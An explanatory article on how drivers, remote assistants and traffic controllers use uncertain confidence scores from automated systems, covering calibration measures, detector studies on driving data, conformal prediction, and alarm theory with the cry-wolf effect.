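# How human operators rely on automated driving and traffic control systems when the system's confidence is unclear

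## What a confidence score tells an operator, and how it can be unclear

Automated driving and traffic control systems classify what their sensors detect and predict what will happen next, but never with full certainty. A car travelling at 50 km/h may detect a shape at the kerb 40 metres ahead and report "pedestrian, 60%". The person supervising the car has just under three seconds before it reaches that spot, and must decide whether to brake or leave the driving to the system. The 60% is meant to help with that decision, but whether it does depends on how accurate the number is, what exactly it refers to, and how the person interprets it.

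The label comes from a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a camera image to one of a fixed set of classes: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, other. Many classifiers are neural networks, trained on labelled examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes such a network as producing a predicted class and a confidence score, which is supposed to be the probability that the prediction is right. The network computes a raw value for each class, a function called softmax turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest becomes the score. When a car reports "pedestrian, 60%", the other classes share the remaining 40%, and how they share it matters to a driver. If most of it went to "cyclist", both likely classes mean there is a person at the kerb; if most went to "other", the object may be only a bin. A display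 that shows only the top label leaves this out. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that predictions scored at 60% are right 60% of the time, and networks trained in the usual way are often overconfident.

Many traffic control alerts come from fixed rules rather than a learned classifier. Conflict alert software, for example, typically projects each aircraft's track forward and warns the air traffic controller if the predicted distance between two aircraft falls below a set minimum. Such an alert can be wrong just as easily as a classifier's, but it has no confidence score unless a designer adds one.

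### Who the operators are

An operator is a person who supervises the system and can overrule it. Operators differ in how much time they have to respond and in whether they can check the system's output against another source.

A driver has the best independent view, through the windscreen, but the least time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) explains that drivers must watch the road throughout under partial automation, but under conditional automation they may do something else until the system asks them to resume control, which is called a takeover. The paper also summarises an earlier review of 87 takeover times, which had a mean of 2.96 seconds and came mostly from experiments that gave drivers between 3 and 7 seconds. At that average, a driver who was reading when the pedestrian with the 60% confidence score appeared would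 take control at about the moment the car reached the pedestrian.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that remote assistants, who support driverless cars from an office, step in when a car cannot proceed or its system is unsure how to. They generally give guidance or approvals and do not steer or brake. Waymo's *Advice not control* states that its assistants answer specific requests rather than monitor cars continuously, and that the driving system can reject their advice. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026). An assistant therefore starts each request without having watched the events that led to it. Assistants see the scene through the car's own sensors, after an average one-way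 delay that ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that disclosed one. Their view does not depend on the classifier, but it does depend on the car's cameras, and they can still be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant had given the car incorrect information.

Air traffic controllers usually work from a display of aircraft positions and heights; only those in a tower can look out of the window. A short-term conflict alert gives them perhaps two minutes at most, including the time needed for the radio call and the pilot's response. Their independent knowledge differs from a driver's. For example, a controller may have just told one of the two aircraft to level off, and the alerting software may not have that information. Road traffic operators watch motorways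 from a control room and can close a lane or send a patrol. They often have minutes to respond, and they can turn a camera towards a reported incident if one covers the place.

### Model calibration

A score of 60% is useful at face value only if outputs with that score are right about 60% of the time. This match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is model calibration. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

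$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. No practical system meets this condition exactly, and nobody can test it exactly either, because the score can take any value and a finite test set contains few outputs, if any, at each one.

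Researchers therefore group outputs into bins of similar confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of outputs in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. If a detector makes 100 detections at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the detections, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

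An operator needs to know more than the expected calibration error of 0.10. In this example, all of that error comes from the detections with the highest confidence. Detections scored at 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten, but they are wrong three times in ten. The formula also takes absolute values, so a detector that was underconfident by the same amount would get the same result. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

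### Discrimination

Good calibration alone does not show an operator which outputs to doubt. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every output is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether an output is right or wrong. The score lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

The common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The detector above has an AUROC of about 0.55, counting each tie as half. Relabelling its 0.9 detections as 0.7 would bring the calibration error down to zero, but the scores would still be nearly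 useless for picking out the bad detections. AUROC would stay at about 0.55 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A confidence score can also separate right detections from wrong ones while misstating how likely each is to be right. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a score that sits just below 0.5 for every negative case and just above it for every positive one. A traffic detector built that way would give 49% to all of its wrong detections and 51% to all of its right ones. An operator who had learned this rule could sort them without a mistake, but one who read the scores literally would think every detection was about as likely to be wrong as right. In the experiments of *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), label smoothing, a training method that discourages a network from giving extreme scores, produced calibrated confidence but made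 the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers are lost when a confidence score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose score has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. These figures are for language models answering factual questions, and traffic detectors may separate right from wrong better or worse than that. But an operator who overrules everything below some cut-off faces the same trade-off between accepting errors and rejecting correct outputs, and calibration alone does not remove it.

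### Trust and reliance

How an operator uses a confidence score is a separate matter from how good the score is. The standard account, Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving the task to it. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but other factors also affect reliance, including workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, and the time and effort needed to engage the system. A controller who has little trust in a conflict alert may still act on it because the unit's procedures require it. Questionnaires that find higher trust are therefore weak evidence that people rely on a system more, and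 no evidence that they do so at the right moments.

Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust calibration is easily confused with model calibration, which compares the system's scores with its accuracy and doesn't involve the operator. A road traffic operator has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model if they have learned over several months that its "90%" predictions are right only seven times in ten. A driver who ignores every score after one fright may have badly calibrated trust, even if the model is well calibrated.

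Trust can also be more or less specific. In Lee and See's terms, functional specificity is high when a person trusts one function of the system and not another, and temporal specificity is high when trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment. The practical reason to show a confidence score is that it can help trust change in this second way. A driver can use a record of 95% correct detections to judge what to expect over a year of driving, while a score such as "pedestrian, 60%" applies to the next three seconds.

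Operators over-rely on a system when they follow it although it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject or ignore it although it is right. The older literature often calls these misuse and disuse. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. However, it takes many cases to show that an operator's judgement is at fault. If a confidence score of 90% is accurate, an operator who follows outputs with that score will follow a wrong one about one time in ten, and may have had no better choice that time.

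### Five ways in which confidence is unclear

A confidence score may be wrong, as when a detector reports 90% confidence in the vehicles it identifies but is right about only 70% of them. Operators cannot see this error in a single case, and they may not notice it over many. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Only 26% of those who saw an average stated confidence of 80% recognised it as too high, and 29% of those who saw an average of 60% recognised it as too low. Identifying cities is very different from driving, but the participants looked at the score on every trial, which operators may not do.

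A display may also show a confidence score without indicating what it refers to. If "60%" lights up beside a lane-change symbol, it could be the probability that the object in the next lane is a car, that the lane change will succeed, or that the whole system can handle this stretch of road. The operator would need to look at the object in the first case, cancel the manoeuvre in the second, and take over altogether in the third. Better calibration does not help here, because a number can be accurate for one of these probabilities and misleading if read as either of the others.

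A mid-scale score such as "Pedestrian, 60%" may be perfectly calibrated and still leave a driver at dusk with little to go on, because four such reports in ten are false. Guo and colleagues propose that a car whose detection network is unsure should rely more on its other sensors when it brakes. A driver can similarly look at the kerb, but only if there is time. How likely a danger has to be before an operator should act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which the score does not show.

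Scores change several times a second as new sensor data come in. The score for a cyclist half hidden by parked vans may go from 70% to 40% and back to 75% before a driver has moved a foot to the brake. Labels can be just as unstable. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's developmental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each switch it discarded her tracking history, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing.

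Finally, a score may fall below the threshold for an alert, so the operator sees nothing. Suppose a motorway camera system reports stopped vehicles only at 70% confidence or more, and rates a stationary lorry at 65%. The control room screen then looks exactly as it would if the road were clear. An operator who takes no action because there has been no alert may therefore be missing a stopped lorry. The Tempe car also delayed telling its operator about a hazard, though because of a fixed delay rather than a confidence threshold. When its system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second without alerting the person in the driver's seat, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. According to the NTSB, that second began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

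## Measurements of perception models: does stated confidence match accuracy?

A label such as "pedestrian, 60%" starts out as a list of raw scores, one for each class. A classifier might give a shape at the kerb 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "other". These scores have no unit and can be negative. The softmax function raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

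$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its share of the total. The three powers, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, add up to 64.7. "Pedestrian" therefore gets 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84, "cyclist" gets 0.11 and "other" gets 0.04. The shares always add up to 1 (apart from rounding), even when the true class is not on the list, so a network with no class for horses may report a horse as a cyclist with high confidence.

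Many object detectors use a related function, the sigmoid, which separately converts each class's raw score into a number between 0 and 1, so the numbers need not add up to 1. With either function, any match between score and accuracy has to come from training or a later correction.

### Why training pushes confidence up

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. If the shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, a confidence score of 0.84 gives a loss of 0.17. The label is already right, but training can still lower the loss by moving the raw scores further apart. If they double to 8, 4 and 2, the confidence score rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02, with no change in the label.

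Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the networks of 2017. Once a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. It remains confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. In one 110-layer network, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Engineers who keep the most accurate version of such a network therefore get poorer confidence scores. Calibration error also grew with the network's depth and width, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large internal weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors is the cause.

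The 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5% on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a much smaller and older network, had a calibration error of 4.9% on the same photographs but classified fewer of them correctly. Most of the networks in the study had calibration errors between 4% and 10%, including one that identified car models (4.3%) and a 152-layer network tested on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes (5.5%).

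### Temperature scaling

The correction that Guo and colleagues recommend divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the raw scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. "Cyclist" rises to 0.23 and "other" to 0.14. The chosen class does not change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training.

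This single temperature cut the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of the 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%, without changing accuracy. In a detector that uses sigmoids, applying one temperature to all classes doesn't change discrimination either.

Two other corrections are common in work on detectors. Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and maps each old score to a new one. All three methods depend on the images encountered in use resembling those used to fit the correction.

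### Current image classifiers

Recent image classifiers may not share the overconfidence of those from 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the recent ones tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the recent designs, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4%. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

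Underconfidence partly protected the recent designs when the images got worse. Blur, noise, simulated fog and similar faults reduce accuracy faster than confidence, so an underconfident network becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Correcting the confidence scores beforehand removes this protection. For EVA, another recent design, temperature scaling fitted on clean images increased the calibration error by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of image damage and by 3.4 points at the highest. When the researchers retrained such networks on medical images, calibration error again grew as accuracy fell. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on very large collections of similar pictures rather than to the design of the network. A network retrained on a few thousand road scenes may therefore lose that robustness too.

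Models that match images to text, such as CLIP, can recognize classes they weren't specifically trained on. Without tuning, CLIP had an average calibration error of 4.4% across 11 image collections. CoOp, a common method for tuning CLIP to a task, raised this error on classes left out of the tuning to 12.5% in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and to 12.6% in *M-PFT* (2026). *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested methods that adapt the model while it is in use. On four altered versions of ImageNet, one method raised accuracy from 57% to 63% but also raised calibration error from 5% to 28%. An update can therefore make a system more accurate but its confidence scores much less reliable, and an operator who had learned what the old scores meant would have no warning of the change.

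### Object detectors on driving data

An object detector marks each object it finds with a box, a class and a confidence score. Researchers count a box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the box of a labelled object enough, commonly by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Calibration error compares the confidence score with precision, the share of boxes that are correct. An object that the detector misses completely has no box or score, so it is left out of the calculation.

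*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two detectors' confidence matched their accuracy on nuScenes, a set of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The camera-based detector had an average calibration error of 8.6%. The detector based on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, was more accurate, but its average calibration error was 15.5% and its confidence scores were too high.

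These figures depend on how a detector is measured and trained. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show that the result changes with the lowest score at which a box counts. One of their five detectors ranked worst for calibration at the usual cut-off of 0.3 but best at 0.7. A detector for Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, had an error of 13.8% after a training routine designed for a much larger collection, and 2.9% after longer training on larger images. A published error rate therefore describes one trained model at one cut-off and is a poor guide to other models with the same name.

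### Calibrated on average, wrong at night

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.8, 900 of them by day and 100 at night. If 747 of the daytime detections and 53 of the night-time ones are correct, 800 are correct overall, so the detector is perfectly calibrated at that score. But its accuracy is 83% by day and 53% at night. The score a driver sees at night is therefore 27 points too high, and no single temperature can correct it without pushing the daytime scores further below daytime accuracy.

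The same thing can happen with any group that is a small part of the data. Distant objects fill few pixels, and *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes confidence errors that vary with the size of the box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) fits the correction to a box's position and size as well as its score. Rare classes have the same problem. When Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted one isotonic correction for all ten classes of their LiDAR detector, the error averaged over the classes was still 9.9%. Separate corrections for each class reduced it to 1.9%. Even then, a correction fitted to a whole dataset does not guarantee that each detection is better calibrated, as *Can We Trust You?* (2019) points out for a driving detector.

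Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them without adjustment on a second dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The last column of the table gives the fall in mean average precision, the usual measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Rain | Night | Fall in mean average precision at night |
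|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20% | 28% | 26% | 50% |
| DETR | 44% | 55% | 58% | 63% |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated on clear days, and their calibration was worse in rain and at night. Some of the increase in calibration error may come from the change of dataset rather than the weather, since Faster R-CNN's calibration error also rose to 24% in fog, where its mean average precision did not fall.

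The three YOLO models are harder to interpret, because their calibration error stayed very low at night while their mean average precision fell by more than half. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people on clear days and 36% at night, and calibration error does not count the people it missed. The choice of cut-off may also have contributed to the low figures. A detector can output many boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong, and these boxes alone will bring the average error down. A detector can therefore have a low calibration error at night and still miss most of the people on the road.

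Correcting the scores afterwards helps less when conditions change, though how much less varies widely. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their detectors on simulated sensor faults, which raised the uncorrected errors to 13.0% for the camera and 22.5% for LiDAR. A single temperature fitted on normal data barely helped the camera detector, leaving an error of 12.3%. Isotonic regression fitted separately for each class reduced the errors to 7.4% for the camera and 7.1% for LiDAR, compared with 3.0% and 1.9% on normal data. The researchers' own method, which lowers confidence when an object looks unlike those in the training data, did only slightly better than isotonic regression on the simulated faults (7.2% and 6.9%).

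In one test by Kuzucu and colleagues, a correction fitted on the wrong data increased the error of a detector of everyday objects. The error was 12.8% without correction, 14.2% with isotonic regression fitted on a different photo collection, and 1.3% with the same method fitted on images from the detector's own collection. Developers who want to correct scores for night driving need enough labelled night scenes to include the rare classes.

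### What happens after the detector

The score on an operator's display may differ from the one the detector produced. It can first change when software removes duplicate boxes around the same object. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) finds that such clean-up steps significantly affect calibration.

A tracker then links detections from one camera frame to the next and combines them to estimate what each object is. Suppose it starts with even odds that an object is a pedestrian, and the detector reports 60% in every frame. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. After ten frames the odds are about 58 to 1, and the tracker's confidence is 98%. This calculation is right only if each frame is independent evidence. Ten frames taken within one second mostly show the object from the same angle with the same shadows, so if the first is misleading,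 the others probably are too. Combining frames can still work well if the model accounts for their similarity. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) predicts whether a vehicle is about to change lanes, and the probabilities from its filter had a calibration error below 10% even before correction.

Trackers also estimate an object's position, often with a Kalman filter, which averages the predicted and newly measured positions, giving more weight to the one with the smaller stated uncertainty. If a detector's stated position error is too small, the filter follows a bad measurement too closely. The track may then jump away from the object, and the software may drop the track or start a new one, as the car in Tempe did each time it relabelled the woman crossing the road.

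When a system combines data from several sensors, errors in each sensor's stated confidence carry over into the result. Suppose a camera reports a pedestrian at 90% and LiDAR at 30%. Starting from even odds and treating the sensors as independent, the system multiplies odds of 9 by odds of 0.43 and arrives at 79%. If the camera's "90%" detections are right only 70% of the time, the correct figure is 50%. Other errors in confidence could lead the system to dismiss a real pedestrian.

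Finally, the software drops any object whose score is below a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) sets this threshold by how many false alarms a designer will accept to avoid one missed object. If the designer accepts 10, the system should keep every box with at least a 1 in 11 (9.1%) chance of being real. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In fog, 17% of the boxes scored near 9.1% were real, so the model was underconfident and the threshold removed objects the designer had meant to keep.

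### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label, with a stated coverage, which is the share of such sets that contain the true label. A developer who wants 90% coverage might take 999 labelled images that the network has not trained on and record the network's score for the true class in each. The developer then finds the cut-off that 900 of the 999 scores reach. If that cut-off is 0.20, every future set includes all classes that score 0.20 or more. With the softened scores of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, the output for the shape at the kerb would be "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of "pedestrian, 63%".

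The method does not need calibrated scores. Poor scores make the sets larger, but the coverage rate still holds if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that no one could tell the two groups apart once they were shuffled together. Weather breaks this condition because, as Taylor and colleagues note, it lasts for minutes at a time, so a drive through fog is not a random sample from a year of driving. The 90% coverage rate is also an overall average and does not apply to each object or type of scene. If one object in ten appears at night, sets could contain the true label 95% of the time by day and 45% at night and still reach 90% overall.

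Most conformal methods for detectors also apply only to objects that the detector has found. To include missed objects, a developer has to calibrate the detection threshold itself, with a variant called conformal risk control. Taylor and colleagues did this for a standard YOLO detector, with the aim of missing no more than 20% of objects on average. With $n$ calibration images, the rule picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

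$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.2$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. With 100 images, that share may be at most 19.2%; the small margin allows for the limited sample.

A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far more than a driver or remote assistant could check. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box at any usable score, so no threshold could have recovered them. The work is an early preprint. Its detector had no special training on road scenes, so a production system would probably do better. Still, the calibration guarantee limits only the share of missed objects, not the number of false alarms an operator would have to deal with.

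### What these measurements cannot show

Every figure above depends on labels, and the labels are incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined several datasets, including KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes, and added objects the original annotators had left out. Some detectors then scored better, presumably because correct detections of those objects no longer counted as false. Leaving objects out can also make a detector look better than it is. The nuScenes rules exclude labelled objects that returned no LiDAR or radar signal, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), so failing to detect one does not lower a detector's score.

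Averages also give the most weight to the most common objects. In the clear-weather test images that Mahin and colleagues used, 85% of the labelled objects were cars. An operator rarely needs help with a car in plain view and is more likely to look at the score for something half hidden at the kerb, but the average is least informative about such objects.

None of these studies showed the confidence scores to human operators. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues that detectors should flag a scene for human intervention when their output is unreliable. Tests on a dataset can show whether a detector flags the right scenes, but not whether a human notices the flag, believes it or has time to act. Better calibration could even lead to worse decisions for a while. For example, a driver who has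 learned to brake at scores above 0.7 would brake for a pedestrian scored at 0.84. If temperature scaling lowers that score to 0.63, the driver may not brake, even though the new score is closer to the detector's actual accuracy.

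## Alarm theory and its tests: when to act on an uncertain alert

A driver who brakes only at scores above 0.7 has set a threshold, perhaps without noticing. An alarm's designer also sets one when deciding how strong the evidence of danger must be before a warning sounds. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, applies to both. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an alarm's four possible outcomes. If there is a danger, the alarm may sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). If there is none, it may sound (a false alert) or stay silent (correct silence, technically a "correct rejection").

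Alarm researchers call an alarm's ability to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones its sensitivity. They measure it with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average dangerous situation and the average harmless one on the scale the alarm uses. An alarm with a d′ of 0 does no better than guessing. Better sensors and algorithms raise d′, while moving the alarm's threshold only reduces misses by adding false alerts, or the reverse.

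### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 95% of the dangerous encounters and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 dangers, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 1% of the 99,900 harmless encounters, or 999 times. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are therefore true, which is about 9%. In general, with a danger rate $r$, a hit rate $h$ and a false alert rate $f$, the share of true alerts is

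$$\text{PPV} = \frac{r h}{r h + (1-r) f}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of silent encounters that are safe, is very high in this example because only 5 of the 98,906 are dangerous.

The designer can increase the share of alerts that are true by raising the threshold, but the alarm will then miss more dangers. The table shows this tradeoff per 100,000 encounters, assuming the evidence is normally distributed and the alarm's sensitivity stays the same.

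| Threshold | Hit rate | False alert rate | Dangers missed | False alerts | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| As in the example | 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.09% | 20 | 87 | 48% |

Alarms that predict further ahead are harder to make accurate, because the paths of vehicles and aircraft become less predictable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that well over half of the alerts in some air traffic conflict detection systems may be false.

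### When an alert deserves a response

An alert that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C_F$ the cost of responding to a false alert and $C_M$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Responding has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and ignoring the alert has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Responding is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

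If an unnecessary response does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99, the operator should respond whenever the chance of danger is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The 9% alert is well above that threshold. Ignoring it does 8.6 units of harm on average and responding does 0.9, so the operator should respond every time, even though ten of every eleven responses will be unnecessary. The operator should also respond to the alarm with the lower alert threshold, because 2% of its alerts are true.

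By the same rule, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian only at scores above 0.7 acts as if needless braking were more than twice as bad as hitting someone. Since no driver believes that, the driver is more likely looking at the kerb as well as the score, or has learned that the scores are too high.

Under this rule, poor model calibration matters only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the decision is the same whether a score of 60% should have been 40% or not. But if a score of 2% should have been 0.5%, the operator will respond when ignoring the alert would have been better.

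### Checking first

Operators often have a third option, which is to look before they respond. If a check costs $K$ and always reveals the truth, it is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{K}{C_M} < p < 1 - \frac{K}{C_F}$$

Schuler gives an equivalent rule, which he credits to Yang. Suppose a glance is a tenth as bad as a needless response. Checking is then best when the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 90%. The 9% alert is within that range, so the operator should look before responding. When there is no alert, the chance of danger is only about 1 in 20,000, which is far too low to justify a check each time.

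When most alerts are false and checking first does little harm, checking is the sensible response. This accounts for much of the hesitation that operators show. A controller who studies two aircraft tracks before speaking, or a driver who looks at the kerb before braking, may not distrust the alarm. Waiting can also improve the evidence because, as Wickens and Colcombe point out, a conflict becomes easier to judge as it develops.

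But pausing to check can turn a real danger into an accident. If checking raises the chance of harm in a dangerous encounter by $q$, its expected cost becomes $K + p\,q\,C_M$. For the 9% alert this is 0.1 + 8.6$q$, compared with 0.9 for responding at once. Checking is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 9 percentage points to the chance of harm in a dangerous encounter.

A controller with two minutes before a predicted conflict can usually spend five seconds checking the tracks and still have plenty of time to act. The driver approaching the pedestrian at 50 km/h, 40 metres away, has much less time. An attentive driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road (at 7 m/s²) needs about 28 metres to stop. The remaining 12 metres allow just under 0.9 seconds for a check. After that the car can no longer stop in time, so a driver who is still unsure should already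 be braking. A partial response, such as lifting off the accelerator while looking, helps here and does little harm if the alert turns out to be false.

People sometimes keep checking alerts even when checking lowers their score. Schuler had 125 students fly a simulated drone while an automated aid reported possible threats. To check a report against the camera images, they had to switch away from the flying task. A correct decision about a threat was worth up to 5 points, but participants scored about 4 points lower on the flying task in trials when they checked. Checking therefore gained a net of about 1 point, while a blind guess that was right half the time gained 2.5. By Schuler's calculation, participants should never have checked. They checked between 63% and 85% of alerts in the first quarter of the session, depending on how often the alerts were true, and still checked between 40%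 and 65% in the last quarter. Nobody had told them how accurate the aid was, so some early checking was a way to find out. The 4-point loss is also a rough estimate, because it compares trials in which people chose to check with trials in which they did not.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguished two ways an operator depends on an alarm: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence, which means taking no action when it doesn't and so being free to attend to something else. In theory, false alerts reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance on silence because an operator who knows the alarm misses dangers has to keep watching the raw data.

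After many false alerts, operators respond to true ones late or not at all. This loss of compliance is known as the cry-wolf effect, and laboratory experiments show it more clearly than air traffic control records do. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, in which the share of true alarms varied from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms, the share who responded to nearly every alarm fell from 90% to 8% as the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 50%. When even fewer alarms were true, many participants ignored almost all of them.

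Others responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. In the example above, an operator who responded to a random 9% of alerts would act on only eight or nine of the 95 detected dangers. With costs of 1 and 99, the total cost would be about 9,200 per 100,000 encounters, compared with about 1,500 for responding to every alert and 9,900 for ignoring them all.

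In a further experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could check each alarm and ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. But a heavier workload from the other task made participants ignore alarms again. Access to the raw data can therefore prevent much of the cry-wolf effect, but operators also need time to use it.

The effects of false alerts and misses partly overlap. Schuler describes a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people flew simulated missions while an aid monitored for system failures. The aid made ten correct detections and either five false alerts or five misses. False alerts mainly harmed the response to failures, and misses mainly harmed the other tasks, as the theory predicts. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that an aid prone to false alerts reduced both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence, and that participants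 tracked a target worse with it than with no aid. False alerts may have this broader effect because they are obvious mistakes that lower an operator's opinion of the whole system, while misses can go unnoticed.

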